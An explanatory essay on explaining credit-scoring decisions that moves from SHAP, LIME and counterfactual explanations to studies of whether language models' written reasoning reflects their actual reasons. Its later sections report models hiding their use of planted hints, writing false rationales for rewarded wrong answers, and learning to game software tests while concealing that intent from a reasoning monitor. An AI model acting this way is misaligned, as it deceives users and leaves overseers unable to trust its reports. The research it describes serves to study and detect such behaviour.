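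Bank A takes 75 points off a customer's credit score for missed payments and 75 for a risky postcode. Bank B takes off 150, but only when both are present. Lucie has both, so she scores 550 at either bank. SHAP, a popular method for listing the reasons behind a score, starts from a comparison case (here a customer with neither problem), adds the facts in every possible order, and averages the effect of each. At bank A, missed payments take off 75 points in either order. At bank B they take off nothing if added first and 150 if added second, which also averages 75. The same is true of the postcode, so SHAP produces identical lists for the two banks, although bank B never takes off 75 points.

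The other kind of answer works better here. If the cut-off is 650, bank B can tell Lucie that it would have accepted her if she had paid on time. Bank A can't, because she would still have scored only 625. But bank B could also tell her, just as truthfully, that it would have accepted her if she had lived elsewhere. It can choose which explanation to give, and will probably choose the one that makes the rejection sound like her fault.

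A statement about what would have changed an applicant's score is a causal claim about the system, and anyone with access to the system can test it by altering the input and running it again. But the system relies on correlation to link the input to repayment, which is what the bank cares about. If people who apply for loans at three in the morning default more often, a network may lower their scores for applying at that hour. "You would have been accepted at noon" then correctly explains the score, but applying at noon would not have made the customer more likely to repay.

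Lists that come from an approximation are weaker evidence. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the complicated one's behaviour around a particular case and takes the list from the simple model, so the list can misdescribe the system that produced the score. Averages over all customers can also mislead. Górski points out that income may carry half the weight in general while credit history decides a particular case, but reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and an Austrian court nevertheless accepted general weights as enough. That position looks harder to defend now that the CJEU has required an explanation of the result as well as of the mechanism.

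All these methods avoid much of the content problem by explaining the score in terms of its inputs. If changing the postcode changes the score, the bank can report that the postcode counted without knowing what the numbers inside the network stand for. But this leaves some of Lucie's questions unanswered. A postcode can stand in for income or ethnicity, and changing it gives the same result whichever of these the network has in effect learned to track. The bank also cannot tell from this test whether the score measures her creditworthiness or predicts what an assessor would have thought of her.

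### Reasons that explain and reasons that justify

Górski thinks technical explanations are the wrong thing to offer customers in any case. Philosophers of science distinguish how someone reached a conclusion from how she defends it, and Górski applies this distinction to credit. We expect a judge to give facts, legal provisions and an argument connecting them to the verdict, not a report of his mood when he decided the case. A bank should likewise give a customer a justification that she can dispute and a regulator can assess. Telling her "the computer gave you 550" is no more adequate than a judge remarking that an expert had reached the same view.

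This is right about what customers can use, since a list of percentages doesn't tell Lucie whether the bank was entitled to count those facts against her. But an excellent justification can have nothing to do with how the decision was made. If SmartCredit marked Lucie down for her postcode and would have accepted her income, the bank could still point out that her income is low for the size of the loan and that its lending policy permits refusal on that ground. Unless someone at the bank reconsidered her application and refused it because of her income, the letter would misstate why she was refused.

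A true explanation can also fail to justify a decision. In Cappelen and Dever's story, Lucie wonders whether SmartCredit marked her down for following fans of French film on Twitter. For an ordinary consumer loan, the credit directive doesn't allow lenders to use social networks as an outside source of information about a borrower. If following those accounts lowered her score, the bank couldn't explain the score honestly without admitting that it had broken the rules. Lucie needs the explanation because it would reveal the violation, but a bank that only had to justify its decision would have an incentive to give her a different reason.

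### When a model writes out its reasoning

The language model that might replace SmartCredit seems to solve this difficulty, because it gives its reasons in English. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained, largely by rewarding correct final answers, to write out some working before they answer. Before recommending a refusal, such a model might write that Lucie's income is too low for the loan.

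That sentence can be meaningful and true without being the reason for the recommendation. Its meaning comes from English, and its truth depends on Lucie's income. Whether her income led to the refusal is a fact about the model, and the sentence would look the same if her postcode had led to it. So someone who reads the working as the model's reasons is attributing content to whatever produced the answer, as well as to the words.

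The attribution can be tested. If low income was the reason, then raising the income in the file should tend to change the recommendation. The written text can also be a cause, since a model takes in what it has written so far when it produces the next word. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it to see whether the final answer would change. On some tasks the reasoning mattered a lot, and on others the model gave much the same answers without it.

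### Planted hints

A more direct test is to give a model a reason for an answer and see whether that reason appears in the text the model writes. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked a model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or computer code that showed the answer. They then looked at the cases where the model gave the hinted answer only when it had the hint. In most of these cases the hint must have changed the answer, and Chen and colleagues corrected for changes that happen by chance.

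Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working disclosed its use of the hint in 25% of such cases, and the figure for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was 39%. For hints stating that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Working that left out the hint was on average longer than working that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

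Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where hints pointed to wrong answers and the training rewarded those answers. The models learned to follow the hints in over 99% of cases. In most of the settings, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, and often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead. Those arguments left out the hint and also gave a false impression of where the answer came from, even though each sentence in them had a meaning.

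The experiment is weaker evidence about problems that a model can't solve without writing. A model can follow a professor's opinion in a single step, so it doesn't need to write the hint down. In a study later in 2025, METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI systems, made the hints harder, so that a model had to work something out before it could use them. The models then almost always showed in their working that they were using the hint. So the written text is a better guide to the steps a model needs to write down than to other influences on its answer.

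Models also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted anything. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. Some models answered "yes" to both and gave plausible reasons each time, which suggests that they were leaning towards "yes" before they gave any reasons. By the study's measure, this happened in 13% of pairs with GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, but in only 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning.

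### Two ways of adding 36 and 59

Hints can show that a model's account leaves something out, but not what happened instead. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for that inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They replaced parts of the model with features that people could label, traced how the features affected one another, and checked the results by switching features on and off in the original model.

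Claude uses two parallel processes to add 36 and 59. One roughly estimates the sum, at around 92. The other works out only the last digit, from the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

That is how schools teach addition, and it is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it appears not to be how Claude did it. Claude probably learned to add because adding correctly reduced its error in training, and learned to describe addition from people's descriptions, with nothing in training requiring the two to match. However, Claude gave this description after it had answered. If it had first written down the carried digit and then used it, the description might have been accurate for that calculation.

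In another example, the group asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and mentioned that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Before giving its answer of 4, Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that five times 0.8 is 4. The cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. The internal trace indicated that Claude had got 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested 4, although its written working presented 0.8 as a step towards the answer.

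These findings depend on uncertain labels that people gave to features, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. But the interpretation of the addition has an advantage over many others, because it predicts what should happen to the answer when researchers interfere with the feature for the last digit and leave the estimate alone.

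### Who can catch a wrong attribution

When a model acts over many steps, its written plans are useful for supervising it. In a 2025 study of models learning to write software, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to look for cheating, such as code that made tests pass without solving the problem. The second model caught about 95% of the cases they examined when it could read the first model's written reasoning, compared with about 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers also penalised the first model for writing down an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing the intention down. The plans were informative as long as training did not penalise their content. Researchers reported in late 2026 that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

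In the software example, the researchers could inspect the code and see for themselves whether the model had cheated. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice and reads its reasoning usually has no such check. She can check whether the sentences are true, but to find out whether they report the cause of the advice, she would have to vary her question and compare the answers, which few people do. Developers can run hint experiments and look at internal states, but a good result on test questions is only indirect evidence about the answer she received.

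The reasons given for credit decisions are easier to check. A company can rerun its system with one fact changed, and a court or a data-protection authority can demand to see the formula. CK's case progressed because there was an actual assessment to compare with what the agency had told her, though she couldn't have made the comparison alone and it took years of litigation. These checks cover only the inputs and the result. They can expose a false statement that Lucie's missed payments lowered her score, but not a mistaken belief that the score stands for her creditworthiness.

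A bank that uses a reasoning model could combine the two kinds of check. It could take 1,000 old applications, change only the postcode, and run the model again. If 60 recommendations changed and the written reasons mentioned the address in only 9 of them, the bank would know that the reasons in the other 51 left out something that decided the case. A letter giving a customer those reasons might be clear, grammatical and correct about the customer's finances, and still not describe the principles the system had actually applied.
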